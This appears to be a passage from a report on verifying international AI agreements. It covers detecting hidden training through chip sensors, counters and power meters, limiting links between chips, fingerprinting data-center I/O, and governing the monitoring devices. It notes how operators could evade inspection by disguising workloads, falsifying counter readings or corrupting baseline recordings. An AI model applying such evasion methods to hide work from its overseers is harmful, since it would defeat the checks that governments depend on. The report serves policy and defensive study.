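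This is the most encouraging technical result so far, but the experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works. If each of 20,000 chips had its own sensor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 2,300 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

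The method also depends on an accurate original recording. If inspectors forget to include some permitted work, the system raises constant alarms, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the system may miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would need to control the recording closely and regularly test the system with known training runs.

Reading a chip's internal counters is cheaper than installing sensors because it needs no extra equipment, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents this kind of monitoring as a minimally invasive option for regulators. However, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values. A meter for the whole data center is harder to falsify and easier to install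 than thousands of sensors, but training is harder to detect from its readings.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead of trying to recognize training. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips but only very slow links between groups. A group running a model that produced 100,000 words a second would send out less than a megabyte of plain text a second. In training, one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is about 2 terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at 1 megabyte a second. Better methods of training over slow connections would make this limit less effective, but inspectors could impose it without seeing any of the operator's code.

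A limit on training alone can miss some dangerous progress, so an agreement might also have to cover running models for customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that proofs of which model produced an answer would matter more in an agreement between governments than in domestic regulation.

### Checking work without revealing it

To re-run training, an inspector's computer needs the weights, code and data, which neither government would let the other's inspectors copy.

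In theory, a developer could use cryptography to prove to an inspector that a computation ran correctly without revealing the weights or data. But generating such a proof for a large training run would take vastly more computation than the run itself. Ansari counts cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty would need.

A cheaper alternative is a small computing facility that both governments help secure. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the results. The inspected country controls what leaves the building, so it can protect its secrets. If each test reveals only whether the developer passed, 3,200 tests reveal 400 bytes of information, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte.

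Confidential computing offers similar protection without a separate building. The chip keeps data encrypted and makes it available only to a program that both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Those organizations were cooperating, and a government trying to cheat would be a much tougher test.

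Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It converts everything that passes through into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. If the inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them against the declared work. Checking 3,200 records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

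Each side can monitor the parts of the device that it doesn't trust, so the two governments don't need to agree on a single trustworthy processor. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not stop secret training inside the data center, but it should make the resulting model hard to get out. Inspectors would also have to watch the building for hidden connections and people carrying out storage drives.

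Operators would have to keep customers' requests long enough for inspectors to sample them, and those requests may include medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Privacy is a much bigger obstacle than expense, since storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model.

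### Existing chips and new ones

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. The table shows his ratings for the five that monitor how customers use chips.

| Mechanism | Rating | Does it need new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Available now | No |
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | No |
| Power monitoring | Available now for rough estimates, near-term for identifying AI work | No |
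| Software that recognizes training | Available now if operators cooperate, near-term if they don't | No |
| On-chip counting of operations | Needs research and development | Yes, for a version that resists tampering |

Today's mechanisms mostly suit domestic regulation, where officials can punish a company that lies. A treaty needs methods that work against a dishonest government, and these are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread. If work began in earnest now, the technology would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The H100 already has counters for operations, but its designers intended them for finding faults and didn't design them to resist tampering.

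Older chips will remain in use in the meantime. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will provide less than 3 percent of it in four years, but they will still be able to train any model they can train today. Inspectors could add sensors to these older chips. Scher and Thiergart propose adding secure processors to existing chips to confirm their location, and these processors could also monitor what the chips do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores inferring how busy a chip is from its timing and memory use, without relying on trusted software inside it. Inspectors could use these signals to tell that a chip is working, but they would need other evidence to tell what it is working on.

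Most published proposals rely on people to check what declared chips are used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements. Seven use on-site inspectors, four use on-chip checks, and three re-run declared work.

The technical methods have received little funding. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors that monitor AI chips, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware. Together these come to at most $14.1 million, about a quarter of what Hao Global agreed to pay for a single order of 2,400 chips.

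### Who controls the monitoring equipment

A device that lets inspectors see what a chip is doing could also help a spy or saboteur. To reduce this risk, both governments could approve a simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. The devices could also stay offline, with inspectors reading their records on site.

Chips that block forbidden work are more dangerous, because whoever controls the permissions could shut down a rival's data centers. An agreement could require several governments to approve any shutdown. Or each country could issue permissions for its own chips while inspectors watched, and the inspectors would see every permission but couldn't withhold one. China already suspects that American chips contain backdoors, so it is much more likely to accept the second arrangement.

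Governments could also use the equipment against their own citizens, for example by reading requests to chatbots or identifying dissidents. Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspections to very large computing projects and strictly defining what inspectors may ask. They decline to recommend developing better lie detectors for staff interviews, because governments could easily abuse the detectors elsewhere.
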